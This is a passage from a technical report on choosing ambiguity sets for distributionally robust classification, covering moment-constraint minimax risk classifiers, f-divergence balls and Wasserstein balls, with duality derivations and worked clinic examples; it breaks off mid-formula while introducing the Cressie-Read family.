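# Choosing an ambiguity set for robust classification: moment constraints, f-divergence balls and Wasserstein balls

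## Training against the worst distribution in a set

Distributionally robust classification trains a classifier to perform well under every probability distribution in a chosen set. This report calls that set the ambiguity set; many papers call it an uncertainty set. Ordinary training uses the sample to stand in for all future data, whereas robust training treats it as only a rough guide and includes in the ambiguity set every distribution the designer considers possible. The three main ways to define the set are to specify averages that every distribution must roughly match, to allow all reweightings of the training examples up to a limit, or to allow all distributions produced by moving the examples a limited total distance. The choice affects how hard the training problem is and how cautious the classifier becomes.

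### Classifiers, losses and ordinary training

A classifier takes an input $x$, such as the results of a blood test, and returns a label $y$ from a finite list, such as "ill" or "healthy". The training sample consists of $n$ input-label pairs $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_n,y_n)$, and the standard assumption is that they are independent draws from an unknown distribution $p^*$ over such pairs. *Minimax Risk Classifiers with 0-1 Loss* (Mazuelas, Romero and Grünwald, 2022) writes $h(y|x)$ for the probability that a classification rule $h$ gives label $y$ to input $x$. These probabilities are all 0 or 1 for a deterministic rule, while a randomised rule might return "ill" with probability 0.7 and "healthy" with 0.3.

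The 0-1 loss of a rule on a pair is $\ell(h,(x,y)) = 1 - h(y|x)$. A deterministic rule has loss 1 when it is wrong and 0 when it is right, while the hedging rule above has loss 0.3 on a patient who is ill. A rule's expected 0-1 loss under $p^*$ is its error probability. The rule with the smallest possible error probability is called the Bayes rule, and computing it requires knowing $p^*$.

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) replaces the unknown distribution $p^*$ with the empirical distribution $\hat p_n$, which puts weight $1/n$ on each training example. The learner then picks the rule with the lowest average loss on the sample. If every rule is allowed, the learner may pick one that memorises the sample, which can have zero average loss and be useless on new inputs. Practitioners therefore restrict the search to a family of rules, such as linear classifiers, that is small enough for the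 average loss on the sample to be close to the true expected loss for every rule in the family.

The 0-1 loss is also hard to minimise. It jumps between its values, and minimising it over a family of rules is often NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. The usual remedy is to minimise a surrogate loss that is smoother or at least convex. For labels $y \in \{-1, +1\}$ and a classifier with real-valued score $s(x)$, the hinge loss is $\max(0,\,1 - y\,s(x))$. It is at least 1 whenever the score has the wrong sign, so its average is never below the error rate. The logistic loss is another common choice.

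### The minimax problem

Robust training replaces the single distribution $\hat p_n$ with an ambiguity set $\mathcal U$:

$$\min_{h \in \mathcal F}\ \max_{p \in \mathcal U}\ \mathbb E_p\big[L(h,(x,y))\big].$$

Here $\mathcal F$ is the family of allowed rules and $L$ is either the 0-1 loss or a surrogate. (Strictly, the minimum and maximum are an infimum and a supremum, since no rule or distribution need attain them exactly.) One can read the formula as a game between a learner and an adversary. The learner first commits to a rule $h$. The adversary then sees $h$ and chooses the distribution in $\mathcal U$ that maximizes the expected loss of $h$. This maximum is the worst-case risk of $h$. The learner chooses the rule that minimizes the worst-case risk, and the minimum is the minimax risk.

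ERM is the special case in which $\mathcal U$ contains only $\hat p_n$. At the other extreme, $\mathcal U$ contains every distribution on the possible inputs and labels. Rahimian and Mehrotra (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, note that the problem then becomes classical robust optimisation, which guards against the single worst outcome and ignores probabilities. This set is too large to be useful for classification under the 0-1 loss. For any deterministic rule, the adversary can put all the probability on one input-label pair that the rule gets wrong, so the worst-case risk is 1. The best the learner can do is guess uniformly among the $k$ labels, which gives a minimax risk of $1 - 1/k$. Useful ambiguity sets therefore contain more than $\hat p_n$ but not every distribution.

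The formulation's main attraction is a guarantee that is easy to prove. If $\mathcal U$ contains $p^*$, the adversary maximises over a set that includes the true distribution, so a rule's true expected loss cannot exceed its worst-case risk. This holds for every rule at once, including the one training selects. Mazuelas and colleagues stress that a robust learner, unlike ERM, therefore does not need to restrict the family of rules to guarantee performance on new data. The learner controls the size of $\mathcal U$ instead of the size of $\mathcal F$.

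### Three shapes for the set

A polyhedral moment set needs a feature mapping $\Phi$, a function that turns each input-label pair into a vector of $m$ numbers. The learner estimates the average of each number, usually by its sample mean, collects the estimates in a vector $\tau$, and allows an error of $\lambda_j$ in the $j$-th one:

$$\mathcal U = \{\,p : |\mathbb E_p[\Phi(x,y)] - \tau| \le \lambda\,\},$$

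where the inequality applies to each component separately. The adversary may choose any distribution at all, on any inputs and labels, as long as its averages fall within these intervals.

An f-divergence ball starts from the training examples and gives each a new weight $w_i \ge 0$, with the weights summing to 1. Given a convex function $f$ with $f(1)=0$, such as $f(t)=(t-1)^2$, and a radius $\rho$,

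$$\mathcal U = \Big\{\,\textstyle\sum_i w_i\,\delta_{(x_i,y_i)} : \frac1n \sum_i f(n w_i) \le \rho\,\Big\},$$

where $\delta_{(x_i,y_i)}$ stands for a unit of probability on the $i$-th example. The adversary may make some examples count for more and others for less, but cannot introduce an example that the sample lacks. The quantity $n w_i$ is the ratio of the new weight to the old one, so leaving all the weights alone costs nothing.

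A Wasserstein ball lets the examples themselves change. Let $c(z,z')$ be the cost of moving a unit of probability from the pair $z'$ to the pair $z$, for example the distance between the two inputs. The Wasserstein distance $W(p,\hat p_n)$ is the lowest total cost of rearranging $\hat p_n$ into $p$, much as one might reckon the cheapest way to shovel one pile of sand into the shape of another. With a transport budget $r$,

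$$\mathcal U = \{\,p : W(p,\hat p_n) \le r\,\}.$$

The adversary may move many examples slightly or a few examples far, as long as the total transport cost is at most $r$.

### How duality removes the adversary

The inner maximisation is hard to solve directly because a distribution over a continuous space has infinitely many unknowns. But in all three cases the distribution is subject to only a few constraints, so duality can replace the maximisation over distributions with a minimisation over a few multipliers.

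Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, point out that a familiar result of elementary probability, Markov's inequality, is already a worst-case problem of this kind, and it is small enough to solve by hand. Suppose that $Z$ is a non-negative random number with mean 2 and that the mean is the only information available. How large can the probability of $Z \ge 10$ be? The direct approach is to search through all distributions with mean 2. The dual approach is to look for a straight line $a + bz$ that lies on or above a step function, the function equal to 0 for $z<10$ and to 1 for $z\ge 10$, at every $z \ge 0$. Taking expectations on both sides gives

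$$P(Z \ge 10) \le a + 2b,$$

so any such line yields a valid ceiling. The flat line $a=1$, $b=0$ yields a ceiling of 1, which is no use. The line $a=0$, $b=0.1$ yields 0.2. No line can do better, because the distribution with probability 0.8 at 0 and 0.2 at 10 has mean 2 and reaches 0.2 exactly. The line touches the step at just these two points, and this is how a dual solution reveals the worst-case distribution as well as the worst-case value.

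In training, the classifier's loss replaces the step function. Substituting the dual for the inner maximisation leaves a single minimisation over the classifier's parameters and the multipliers, which standard software can often handle. A moment set adds multipliers for each average it constrains, and a ball adds one for its radius. The dual always gives an upper bound on the worst-case expected loss, and under mild regularity conditions the two are equal.

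### From inventories to classifiers

The idea began outside machine learning, with Scarf's *A Min-Max Solution of an Inventory Problem* (1958), which studied how much stock to buy before demand is known. Scarf assumed that the buyer knows only the mean and variance of demand, and looked for the order with the highest expected profit under the worst distribution with that mean and variance. Such moment sets dominated the field for the next half-century. The name "distributionally robust optimization" came into general use after Delage and Ye adopted it in 2010 for sets in which the mean and covariance are also uncertain.

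Very different distributions can share the same moments, and this weakness of moment sets became harder to accept as data became plentiful. Kuhn and colleagues say this is why researchers turned to neighbourhoods of a reference distribution, typically the empirical one. In *Robust Solutions of Optimization Problems Affected by Uncertain Probabilities* (2013), Ben-Tal, den Hertog and colleagues showed that f-divergence balls arise naturally as confidence sets for a vector of unknown probabilities, and that the resulting linear problems are tractable for most of the usual divergences. Pflug and Wozabal had studied transport-based sets in 2007, but only for distributions on finitely many points. Wasserstein balls became practical for continuous data around 2018, when Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, and separately Zhao and Guan, turned the worst-case problem into a convex program of finite size.

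All three kinds of ambiguity set have been used for classification. Work on classifiers robust to every distribution with a given mean and covariance goes back to Lanckriet and colleagues in 2001, and a Wasserstein version of logistic regression appeared in 2015. In 2022, Mazuelas and colleagues also used moment constraints, but kept the 0-1 loss and allowed every classification rule. Their minimax risk classifier (MRC) is the rule with the smallest worst-case error probability over a polyhedral set of distributions defined by moment constraints.

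### Sampling error and real change

People want robustness for two reasons, which Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, distinguish as overfitting, where the sample is an imperfect picture of the distribution that produced it, and distributional shift, where the classifier is used on data from a different distribution. A hospital that trains a diagnostic classifier on 200 of its own patients and uses it on similar patients only has to worry about the small sample. If it plans to sell the classifier to a hospital with older patients and a different scanner, it also faces distributional shift, which even a million of its own records would not fix.

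The size of the set should reflect this difference. Against sampling error, it makes sense to shrink the set as $n$ grows, because $\hat p_n$ converges to $p^*$. Blanchet and colleagues show that a robust estimator with a suitably shrinking radius converges to the same parameters that one would choose with full knowledge of $p^*$. With a fixed radius, it converges to the solution of the worst-case problem around $p^*$, which is desirable if the deployment data will not follow $p^*$ but a defect otherwise. The choice of fixed radius therefore depends not only on statistical considerations but also on what changes the designer expects and how much risk is acceptable.

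Much of the theory does not address this second case. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, observe that most existing generalisation bounds require a radius that shrinks to zero as $n$ grows, which makes the method a guard against overfitting more than a response to shifts of any real size. Under ERM, the excess loss on the new data contains a term proportional to the distance $d$ between the old and new distributions. Their bound for a Wasserstein ball of radius $r$ replaces $d$ with the distance from the new distribution to the nearest member of the ball, which is $d-r$ when $r$ is below $d$, but adds a penalty that grows with $r$. Once $r$ reaches $d$, a larger ball only increases the penalty. However, $d$ is rarely known and cannot be determined from the training sample alone.

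Corrupted training data are a separate problem, and a worst-case set may make it worse. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas, 2025) describes contamination as changing the distribution from which the training data are then sampled, and any shift as coming after training. Mislabelled examples tend to have high loss, so the adversary in an f-divergence ball gives them extra weight, whereas a statistician who suspects that some labels are wrong wants to discount the examples that fit badly.

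### Sets that are too small and sets that are too large

If the ambiguity set omits the true distribution $p^*$, the worst-case risk is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound on the true risk. An unlucky sample can cause this, and the probability that the set contains $p^*$ is called its coverage. Other sets exclude $p^*$ by construction. Several early robust classifiers considered only distributions whose inputs match the training inputs exactly. With a finite sample from continuous data, such a set never contains $p^*$, and Mazuelas and colleagues note that these methods amount to ERM with an unusual surrogate loss. An f-divergence ball around the empirical distribution also excludes $p^*$ when inputs are continuous, whatever its radius, because the ball contains only reweightings of the training points and $p^*$ gives each of those points zero probability. Any guarantee for such a ball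 must therefore rest on something other than coverage.

The opposite failure is to include implausible distributions in the set. The learner then gives up accuracy to protect against them, or reports a risk bound far above the actual error. This is called conservatism, and moment sets are the most prone to it. A ball shrinks to its centre as its radius goes to zero, but a moment set with all its tolerances at zero still contains every distribution with the specified averages, including some that look nothing like the data. Blanchet and colleagues regard this as a serious statistical drawback of sets that constrain only means and covariances, except where the best decision depends only on those moments. Constraining more averages rules out more distributions, so the choice of features matters at least as much as the width of the intervals.

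## Sets defined by a finite list of averages

If a clinic knows only that about 70% of its patients are healthy and 30% are ill, its moment set contains every distribution over patients and diagnoses with roughly those proportions, whatever the patients' blood test results. In general, a moment set $\mathcal U$ contains every distribution $p$ whose $m$ feature averages $\mathbb E_p[\Phi]$ lie within the tolerances $\lambda$ of the estimates $\tau$.

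With $N$ possible inputs and $k$ labels, a distribution $p$ is a list of $Nk$ non-negative numbers that add up to 1. The designer fixes the values $\Phi_j(x,y)$ in advance, so the average $\mathbb E_p[\Phi_j]=\sum_{x,y}p(x,y)\,\Phi_j(x,y)$ is linear in $p$, and each interval confines $p$ to the region between two parallel hyperplanes. The ambiguity set is therefore a polyhedron. For example, if a test is either positive or negative and there are two possible diagnoses, a distribution consists of four probabilities. The possible distributions form a tetrahedron, and an interval for the share of ill patients restricts them to the slice between two parallel planes.

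Mazuelas, Zanoni and Pérez (2019) point out in *Supervised Classification via Minimax Probabilistic Transformations* that assuming finitely many inputs does not restrict the method in practice, since a digital computer can represent only finitely many. The number can still be enormous. There are $256^{784}$ possible greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, as Mazuelas, Zanoni and Pérez note in *Minimax Classification with 0-1 Loss and Performance Guarantees* (2020).

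For a fixed classification rule, the expected 0-1 loss is also linear in $p$, so it reaches its maximum over the polyhedron at a corner. By a standard result in linear programming, a corner distribution gives positive probability to at most $m+1$ input-label pairs. The adversary can therefore choose a distribution over at most $m+1$ invented patients whose expected loss is at least as high as that of any smooth population in the set.

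### From the adversary to a single minimisation

The learning problem of Mazuelas and colleagues follows from two steps, one for the adversary and one for the learner. Take any rule $h$ and any vector of multipliers $\mu$, one for each feature. For every $p$ in the set,

$$1-\mathbb E_p[h(y|x)] \;=\; 1-\mathbb E_p[\Phi]^\top\mu+\mathbb E_p\big[\Phi(x,y)^\top\mu-h(y|x)\big].$$

The left-hand side is the expected 0-1 loss, and the right-hand side merely adds and subtracts the same quantity. The averages $\mathbb E_p[\Phi]$ differ from $\tau$ by at most $\lambda$, so replacing them with $\tau$ changes the middle term by at most $\lambda^\top|\mu|$. The last term is an average and cannot exceed the largest value of the quantity inside it. Hence

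$$\max_{p\in\mathcal U}\mathbb E_p[\ell]\ \le\ 1-\tau^\top\mu+\lambda^\top|\mu|+\sup_{x,y}\big\{\Phi(x,y)^\top\mu-h(y|x)\big\}.$$

The proof of Markov's inequality uses the same device, placing a straight line above a step function. Here a combination of features replaces the line. Every $\mu$ gives an upper bound on the worst-case risk, and under mild conditions the bound from the best $\mu$ equals that risk. With finitely many inputs, it is enough that the set is not empty. With infinitely many, it is enough that every tolerance is positive and some distribution has feature averages strictly inside all the intervals.

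Now the learner chooses $h$. Call $\Phi(x,y)^\top\mu$ the score of label $y$ at input $x$. The learner wants the smallest number $\nu$ for which some rule satisfies $h(y|x)\ge\Phi(x,y)^\top\mu-\nu$ at every input and label. The probabilities at one input add up to 1, so for any non-empty group $C$ of labels the scores less $\nu$ can add up to at most 1. Solving for $\nu$ gives $\nu\ge\varphi(\mu)$, where

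$$\varphi(\mu)=\sup_{x,\;C}\ \frac{\sum_{y\in C}\Phi(x,y)^\top\mu-1}{|C|}.$$

The value $\nu=\varphi(\mu)$ is attainable. Applying the same inequality to the group of labels whose scores exceed $\varphi(\mu)$ shows that the probabilities they require add up to no more than 1, so a rule that meets all the requirements exists. What remains is a minimisation over $m$ numbers:

$$\min_\mu\ \ 1-\tau^\top\mu+\varphi(\mu)+\lambda^\top|\mu|.$$

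Its value is the minimax risk. Setting $\mu=0$ gives $\varphi(0)=-1/k$ and an objective of $1-1/k$, the risk of guessing uniformly, so the minimax risk over a moment set never exceeds $1-1/k$.

Given a solution $\mu^*$, any rule with $h(y|x)\ge\Phi(x,y)^\top\mu^*-\varphi(\mu^*)$ is a minimax risk classifier. Suppose $\varphi(\mu^*)$ is 0.25 and three labels have scores $\Phi(x,y)^\top\mu^*$ of 0.9, 0.6 and −0.5 at some input. The rule must then give them probabilities 0.65, 0.35 and 0. If the scores at another input are 0.5, 0.3 and −0.5, the lower bounds on the probabilities are 0.25, 0.05 and 0, which leaves 0.7 to distribute. Mazuelas and colleagues divide the lower bounds by their sum, which here gives 5/6, 1/6 and 0, and guess uniformly where every bound is 0. How the rule distributes the remaining probability does not affect the worst-case risk, because a worst-case distribution puts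 no weight on input-label pairs where the rule exceeds its lower bound.

Many users will not want a diagnosis that depends on chance. The deterministic version picks the label with the highest score. Its error probability is at most twice that of the randomised rule, because when the top label is wrong, the randomised rule gives the true label probability at most 1/2 and so has at least a 1/2 chance of error on that example.

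### A check by hand

Return to the clinic and let the only features be indicators of the two labels, with $\tau=(0.7,\,0.3)$ and a tolerance of 0.05 on each. The scores are then $\mu_1$ for "healthy" and $\mu_2$ for "ill" whatever the input, and the objective is

$$1-0.7\mu_1-0.3\mu_2+\max\Big\{\mu_1-1,\ \mu_2-1,\ \tfrac{\mu_1+\mu_2-1}{2}\Big\}+0.05\big(|\mu_1|+|\mu_2|\big).$$

At $\mu=(1,0)$ the maximum is 0 and the objective is $1-0.7+0.05=0.35$. No other $\mu$ gives a lower value, because the adversary can choose a population in which 35% of patients are ill and the blood tests are independent of the diagnosis, and every rule has an error rate of at least 35% there. The corresponding classifier must satisfy $h(\text{healthy}|x)\ge1$, so it labels every patient healthy.

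If the tolerance is widened to 0.25, the interval for the healthy share runs from 0.45 to 0.95. This includes 0.5, so the adversary can make the two diagnoses equally common. The best multipliers are then $\mu=(0,0)$, the classifier chooses each diagnosis with probability 0.5, and the minimax risk is 0.5. The solution changes at a tolerance of 0.2, where the interval around 0.7 first reaches 0.5.

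The term $\lambda^\top|\mu|$ is an L1 penalty, a weighted sum of absolute coefficients that drives unhelpful coefficients to zero. It arises because the adversary pushes the $j$-th average down to $\tau_j-\lambda_j$ if $\mu_j$ is positive and up to $\tau_j+\lambda_j$ if $\mu_j$ is negative, which raises the loss by $\lambda_j|\mu_j|$ in both cases. Practitioners usually choose one overall weight for an L1 penalty by cross-validation. Here each feature has its own weight, set by the precision of its estimated average, and a feature whose average is too uncertain drops out of the classifier.

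### Why the 0-1 loss causes no trouble here

Minimising the number of training errors over linear classifiers is NP-hard, but the problem above is convex even though it uses the same loss. ERM varies the coefficients of a linear classifier, and the loss on an example jumps when the decision boundary passes over it. Averaging the coefficients of two classifiers also does not average their predictions. The minimax learner instead varies the probabilities $h(y|x)$. A mixture of two randomised rules is again a randomised rule, the loss $1-h(y|x)$ is linear in those probabilities, and the largest of many linear functions is convex. *A Minimax Approach to Supervised Learning* (Farnia and Tse, 2016) describes the move from deterministic to randomised rules as an important step towards making the 0-1 loss tractable.

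A search over all rules is easier than a search over linear ones. ERM over all rules is also easy, but it is useless because a rule can minimise the empirical risk by memorising the sample. Memorising gains nothing against a moment set, because the adversary can put probability on inputs outside the sample. Only $m$ coefficients determine the solution, even though the family of rules is unrestricted. Although the problem is convex, solving it can still take a lot of computation, because $\varphi$ involves a search over every input and every group of labels.

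### Error bounds for any rule

The adversary's step in the derivation did not assume that $h$ was a minimax rule. It therefore gives an upper bound on the error of any classifier, including one trained in some other way, and the same argument with the signs reversed gives a lower bound:

$$\overline R(h)=\min_\mu\Big\{1-\tau^\top\mu+\lambda^\top|\mu|+\sup_{x,y}\big[\Phi(x,y)^\top\mu-h(y|x)\big]\Big\},$$

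$$\underline R(h)=\max_\mu\Big\{1-\tau^\top\mu-\lambda^\top|\mu|+\inf_{x,y}\big[\Phi(x,y)^\top\mu-h(y|x)\big]\Big\}.$$

Both are convex problems, and under the earlier conditions both bounds are tight, meaning that some distribution in the set comes arbitrarily close to each bound. For a minimax risk classifier, the upper bound is the minimum found in training, so only the lower bound requires a separate computation. The deterministic version of the classifier requires both computations.

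In the clinic with tolerance 0.05, the rule that calls everyone healthy has an error between 0.25 and 0.35. A rule that answers "healthy" at random 70% of the time has an error between 0.40 and 0.44. The second rule is worse even though its interval is narrower, so a narrow interval is not a reason to prefer a classifier.

The true error lies between the bounds whenever the set contains $p^*$. This condition does not depend on the rule, so the bounds remain valid when many classifiers are compared on the same sample. Methods based on f-divergence and Wasserstein balls yield similar pairs of bounds, but Mazuelas and colleagues note that those methods train by minimising the upper bound on a surrogate loss, whereas here training minimises a bound on the error probability.

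### What the features leave open to the adversary

The adversary is free to change anything about the population that no average records. Suppose that the clinic's test is positive or negative, with the following shares of patients:

| | Test negative | Test positive |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Ill | 0.05 | 0.25 |

The averages that help a classifier are those that relate inputs to labels. For example, suppose that a rule that follows a test for an illness errs on 15% of patients. If the features record only the share of ill patients and the share of positive tests, both without error, the adversary can keep both shares and make the test independent of the illness. The minimax risk is then 0.30, the same as without the test. Adding the share of patients who are both ill and positive fixes all four joint probabilities of illness and test result, which lowers the minimax risk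 to 0.15.

For this reason the usual feature mapping starts from $D$ functions of the input alone and keeps a separate copy for each of the $k$ labels, which gives $kD$ averages. The copy for label $y$ can be nonzero only on examples with that label. The functions may be the measurements themselves, indicators of whether a measurement exceeds a threshold, the outputs of a neural network's last layer, or random functions that approximate a kernel.

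The choice of features can greatly affect the minimax risk. At a different clinic, half the patients are ill and a test gives a reading between 0 and 10. In the sample, every healthy patient has a reading of 0 and every ill patient has a reading of 1. Suppose the features fix the share and the mean reading of each class, with no tolerance. The adversary can then move 90% of the ill patients to a reading of 0 and the remaining 10% to a reading of 10, which leaves their mean at 1. Healthy patients with a reading of 0 now make up 50% of the population, and ill patients with the same reading make up 45%. The best rule calls everyone with that reading healthy, so the minimax risk is 0.45, although the sample separates the classes perfectly. If the features instead record the share of each class with a reading above 0.5, the adversary has to keep every ill patient above the threshold and every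 healthy one at or below it, and the minimax risk is 0.

Mazuelas and colleagues prove that the smallest minimax risk tends to the Bayes risk as the number of features grows, provided that they are random features of a suitable kernel and the tolerances shrink to zero. A poor bound from a few averages is therefore due to those averages, not to a general limitation of moment sets.

An older kind of set fixes means and covariances. The minimax probability machine of Lanckriet and colleagues uses such sets and looks for a hyperplane, which gives a deterministic linear rule, whereas the minimax risk classifier allows every rule. If the mean and covariance are known exactly, the constraints are still linear in $p$, with products of measurements as additional features. If they are uncertain, the covariance is no longer linear in $p$, because it subtracts a product of two means, and restricting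 it to an interval does not define a polyhedron.

The worst-case error bound can be conservative. If a threshold lies halfway between two classes whose means are four standard deviations apart, the fraction of each class on the wrong side can be as large as $1/(1+2^2)=0.2$ by Chebyshev's one-sided inequality, compared with about 0.023 if both classes are normally distributed.

### Fixing the inputs to those in the sample

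Most of the earlier work on minimax classification with the 0-1 loss gave the adversary less freedom. Asif, Xing and colleagues (2015), in *Adversarial Cost-Sensitive Classification*, treated properties of the training data as uncertain in order to avoid minimising an intractable loss directly. Their adversary chooses a probability for each label at each training input, subject to the feature averages, but cannot change the inputs. Farnia and Tse used a set of the same kind with tolerances on the averages, and Fathony, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Multiclass Classification*, studied the game for the 0-1 loss with any number of labels. In symbols, the set is

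$$\mathcal V=\{\,p\in\mathcal U:\ p(x)=\hat p_n(x)\ \text{for every } x\,\}.$$

Consider what this does to the derivation. The adversary can no longer move all its probability to the input where $\varphi$ reaches its supremum, since each training input must keep its weight of $1/n$. The dual problem accordingly has a separate multiplier $\nu_i$ for each training input in place of a single $\nu$, and the supremum over inputs turns into an average over the sample:

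$$\min_\mu\ 1-\tau^\top\mu+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\varphi(\mu,x_i)+\lambda^\top|\mu|,\qquad \varphi(\mu,x)=\max_C\frac{\sum_{y\in C}\Phi(x,y)^\top\mu-1}{|C|}.$$

If $\tau$ is the sample mean of the features, the term $\tau^\top\mu$ is an average over the sample as well. The two averages combine, and the problem becomes ERM with an L1 penalty and the loss

$$\max_C\ \frac{\sum_{y\in C}\big(\Phi(x_i,y)-\Phi(x_i,y_i)\big)^\top\mu+|C|-1}{|C|}.$$

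Fathony and colleagues call this the adversarial zero-one loss. Farnia and Tse found it independently at about the same time and named it the minimax hinge loss. For two labels, let $t$ be the score of the true label minus the score of the other. The loss is $\max\{0,\ (1-t)/2,\ -t\}$, whereas the ordinary hinge loss is $\max\{0,\ 1-t\}$. Between $t=-1$ and $t=1$, the classifier randomises and gives the true label probability $(1+t)/2$, so the middle term is its probability of error.

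The closed formula removes the need to solve a small linear programme for every training example at each step, as the method of Asif and colleagues did. Fathony and colleagues also prove that the adversarial loss is Fisher consistent for any number of labels, which means that minimising its expected value under the true distribution, with no restriction on the scores, leads to the Bayes rule. Of the three multiclass hinge losses that they compare it with, only one is Fisher consistent, and that one often performs poorly when the inputs have few features. *Consistent Robust Adversarial Prediction for General Multiclass Classification* (2018) extends the construction to absolute and squared losses and to a loss for classifiers that may abstain.

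With continuous inputs, fixing them removes the bound on the true risk, because $\mathcal V$ then never contains $p^*$, however wide the tolerances. In the clinic with readings of 0 and 1, fixing the inputs while keeping the same class means lowers the minimax risk from 0.45 to 0, because the adversary can no longer use patients with a reading of 10. The same happens whenever some $\mu$ gives every true label a score at least 1 above its rivals. The loss is then zero on every example, so the objective contains only the penalty $\lambda^\top|\mu|$, which gives little information about patients outside the sample.

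Farnia and Tse prove a different kind of guarantee. They show that the worst-case risk of the learned rule, over a similar set centred on the true distribution, exceeds the minimum possible by at most a constant times $1/(\epsilon\sqrt n)$, where $\epsilon$ is the tolerance. Mazuelas and colleagues object that the error in an average, and hence the natural $\epsilon$, shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, in which case the bound does not shrink. The bound does shrink if $\epsilon$ is fixed at a larger value, but the learned rule is then compared with the best rule for a larger set. Neither choice gives the learner an upper bound on the error on new patients. The method's advantages are that its objective is a plain average over examples, which suits stochastic gradient methods, and that the adversary cannot introduce implausible inputs. It may therefore suit someone who wants a well-behaved training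 loss and will measure the error on held-out data anyway.

### The maximum-entropy reading

One can also approach the problem from the adversary's side. If the learner knew the distribution $p$, the best rule would pick the most probable label at each input, with error

$$H(p)=1-\sum_x\max_y p(x,y).$$

Under the usual conditions, the minimum and maximum can be swapped, so the minimax risk equals the largest value of $H(p)$ over the set. Mazuelas, Shen and Pérez (2020), in *Generalized Maximum Entropy for Supervised Classification*, treat $H$ as an entropy. Shannon's entropy is likewise the smallest expected loss when the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the outcome. Jaynes's principle of maximum entropy is to choose the distribution with the largest entropy among those that match the known averages, and Grünwald and Dawid extended it to general losses in 2004.

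This approach unifies some familiar methods. With the inputs fixed to the sample, the logarithmic loss leads to logistic regression, the squared loss to least squares, and the 0-1 loss to the classifier that Farnia and Tse call the maximum entropy machine. In each case the tolerances on the averages turn into regularisation, so fitting an L1-penalised logistic regression solves a robust problem over a moment set.

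With the 0-1 loss, a rule that is optimal for the maximum-entropy distribution may not be robust. In the clinic with tolerance 0.25, that distribution has equally many healthy and ill patients and an uninformative test, so every rule has error 0.5 and is optimal for it. But if the learner calls everyone ill, the adversary can raise the error to 0.95 by switching to a population that is 95% healthy. Calling everyone healthy has a worst-case risk of 0.55, and only the coin toss keeps the worst case at 0.5. Farnia and Tse attribute the problem to the discontinuity of the 0-1 loss, under which a tiny change in $p$ can change the optimal label, and prove that a suitable randomised rule is still robust.

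### Between the 0-1 loss and cross-entropy

The logarithmic loss, which machine-learning practitioners call cross-entropy, is the standard choice for training neural networks. It is easy to optimise but punishes a confident mistake without limit, which is harmful if the mistake is in the training label. The 0-1 loss of a randomised rule never exceeds 1. Bondugula, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026), in *Minimax Generalized Cross-Entropy*, extend the minimax method to a family of losses that connects the two:

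$$\ell_\beta(h,(x,y))=\beta\big(1-h(y|x)^{1/\beta}\big),\qquad \beta\ge1.$$

At $\beta=1$ this is the 0-1 loss, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches $-\log h(y|x)$. If a rule gives the recorded label probability 0.01, the loss is 0.99 at $\beta=1$, 1.8 at $\beta=2$ and about 4.6 in the limit.

These losses were in use before. Earlier methods turned scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates the scores and divides by their sum, whatever the value of $\beta$. For finite $\beta$ the resulting loss is not convex in the scores, and the methods tend to underfit on difficult data. In the minimax version the conversion depends on $\beta$. Writing $s_y$ for the score of label $y$, the classifier is

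$$h(y|x)=\Big(\frac{s_y+\nu}{\beta}+1\Big)_+^{\beta},$$

where the subscript plus replaces negative values with zero and $\nu$ is the number that makes the probabilities at $x$ add up to 1. For $\beta=1$ this has the same form as the rule for the 0-1 loss with fixed inputs, and in the limit it is the softmax. In between there is no formula for $\nu$, but a simple bisection finds it. The training objective is convex in the scores for every $\beta$. It is therefore convex in $\mu$ when the features are fixed, though not in the weights of a neural network that learns the features at the same time.

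The worst-case label probabilities are proportional to $h(y|x)^{(\beta-1)/\beta}$. If the classifier gives two labels probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 and $\beta=2$, the adversary's probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25. With cross-entropy they would equal the classifier's, and with the 0-1 loss they would be one half each. Smaller values of $\beta$ therefore move the adversary's probabilities away from the classifier's confident predictions and closer to uniform. In tests on four image datasets with 20% or 40% of the labels corrupted, intermediate values of $\beta$ chosen by cross-validation gave higher accuracy than either cross-entropy or the 0-1 loss.

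The loss $\ell_\beta$ is never smaller than the 0-1 loss and exceeds it by at most $\beta-1$, so the minimax value for $\ell_\beta$ also bounds the error probability of the randomised rule, and the bound is tighter for smaller $\beta$. The bound requires $p^*$ to lie in the ambiguity set. Bondugula and colleagues make this possible by fixing the distribution of inputs to the true one rather than to the sample. The adversary then controls only the labels, as in the earlier work, but over the whole population. Because the true input distribution is unknown, training uses the inputs at hand instead. The value computed in training is therefore an estimate of the bound, and it may be too low when the network is flexible and there are few examples.

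## f-divergence balls and reweighted data

The adversary of a moment set can invent patients as long as the averages come out right. In an f-divergence ball around a sample, the adversary can only reweight the patients already there. With $r_i=n w_i$ for the ratio of new to old weight and $\ell_i$ for the classifier's loss on example $i$, the worst-case risk is

$$\max_{r\ge 0}\Big\{\frac1n\sum_i r_i\ell_i:\ \ \frac1n\sum_i r_i=1,\ \ \frac1n\sum_i f(r_i)\le\rho\Big\}.$$

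The problem depends on the classifier only through its $n$ losses, which makes the problem easy to solve but also causes its main weakness in classification.

### The price of a change in weight

The f-divergence of a distribution $p$ from a reference $q$ is the average of $f(p/q)$ under $q$, where $f$ is convex and $f(1)=0$. The Kullback-Leibler divergence has $f(t)=t\log t-t+1$. Many authors write only $t\log t$, which gives the same divergence because the ratio $p/q$ averages 1 under $q$. The chi-square divergence has $f(t)=(t-1)^2$. Total variation has $f(t)=|t-1|/2$ and equals the share of the weight that the adversary moves from some examples to others.

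These functions differ most in how they treat concentration on a few examples. Multiplying the weight of one example by ten adds $81/n$ to the chi-square divergence, about $14/n$ to the Kullback-Leibler divergence and $4.5/n$ to total variation. A radius therefore means nothing until one knows which divergence it refers to. Conventions vary as well. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, put a factor of 1/2 in front of the chi-square divergence, so their radius $\rho$ corresponds to $2\rho$ here. They work with the Cressie-Read family,

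$$f_k(t)=\frac{t^k-kt+k-1}{k(k-1)},$$

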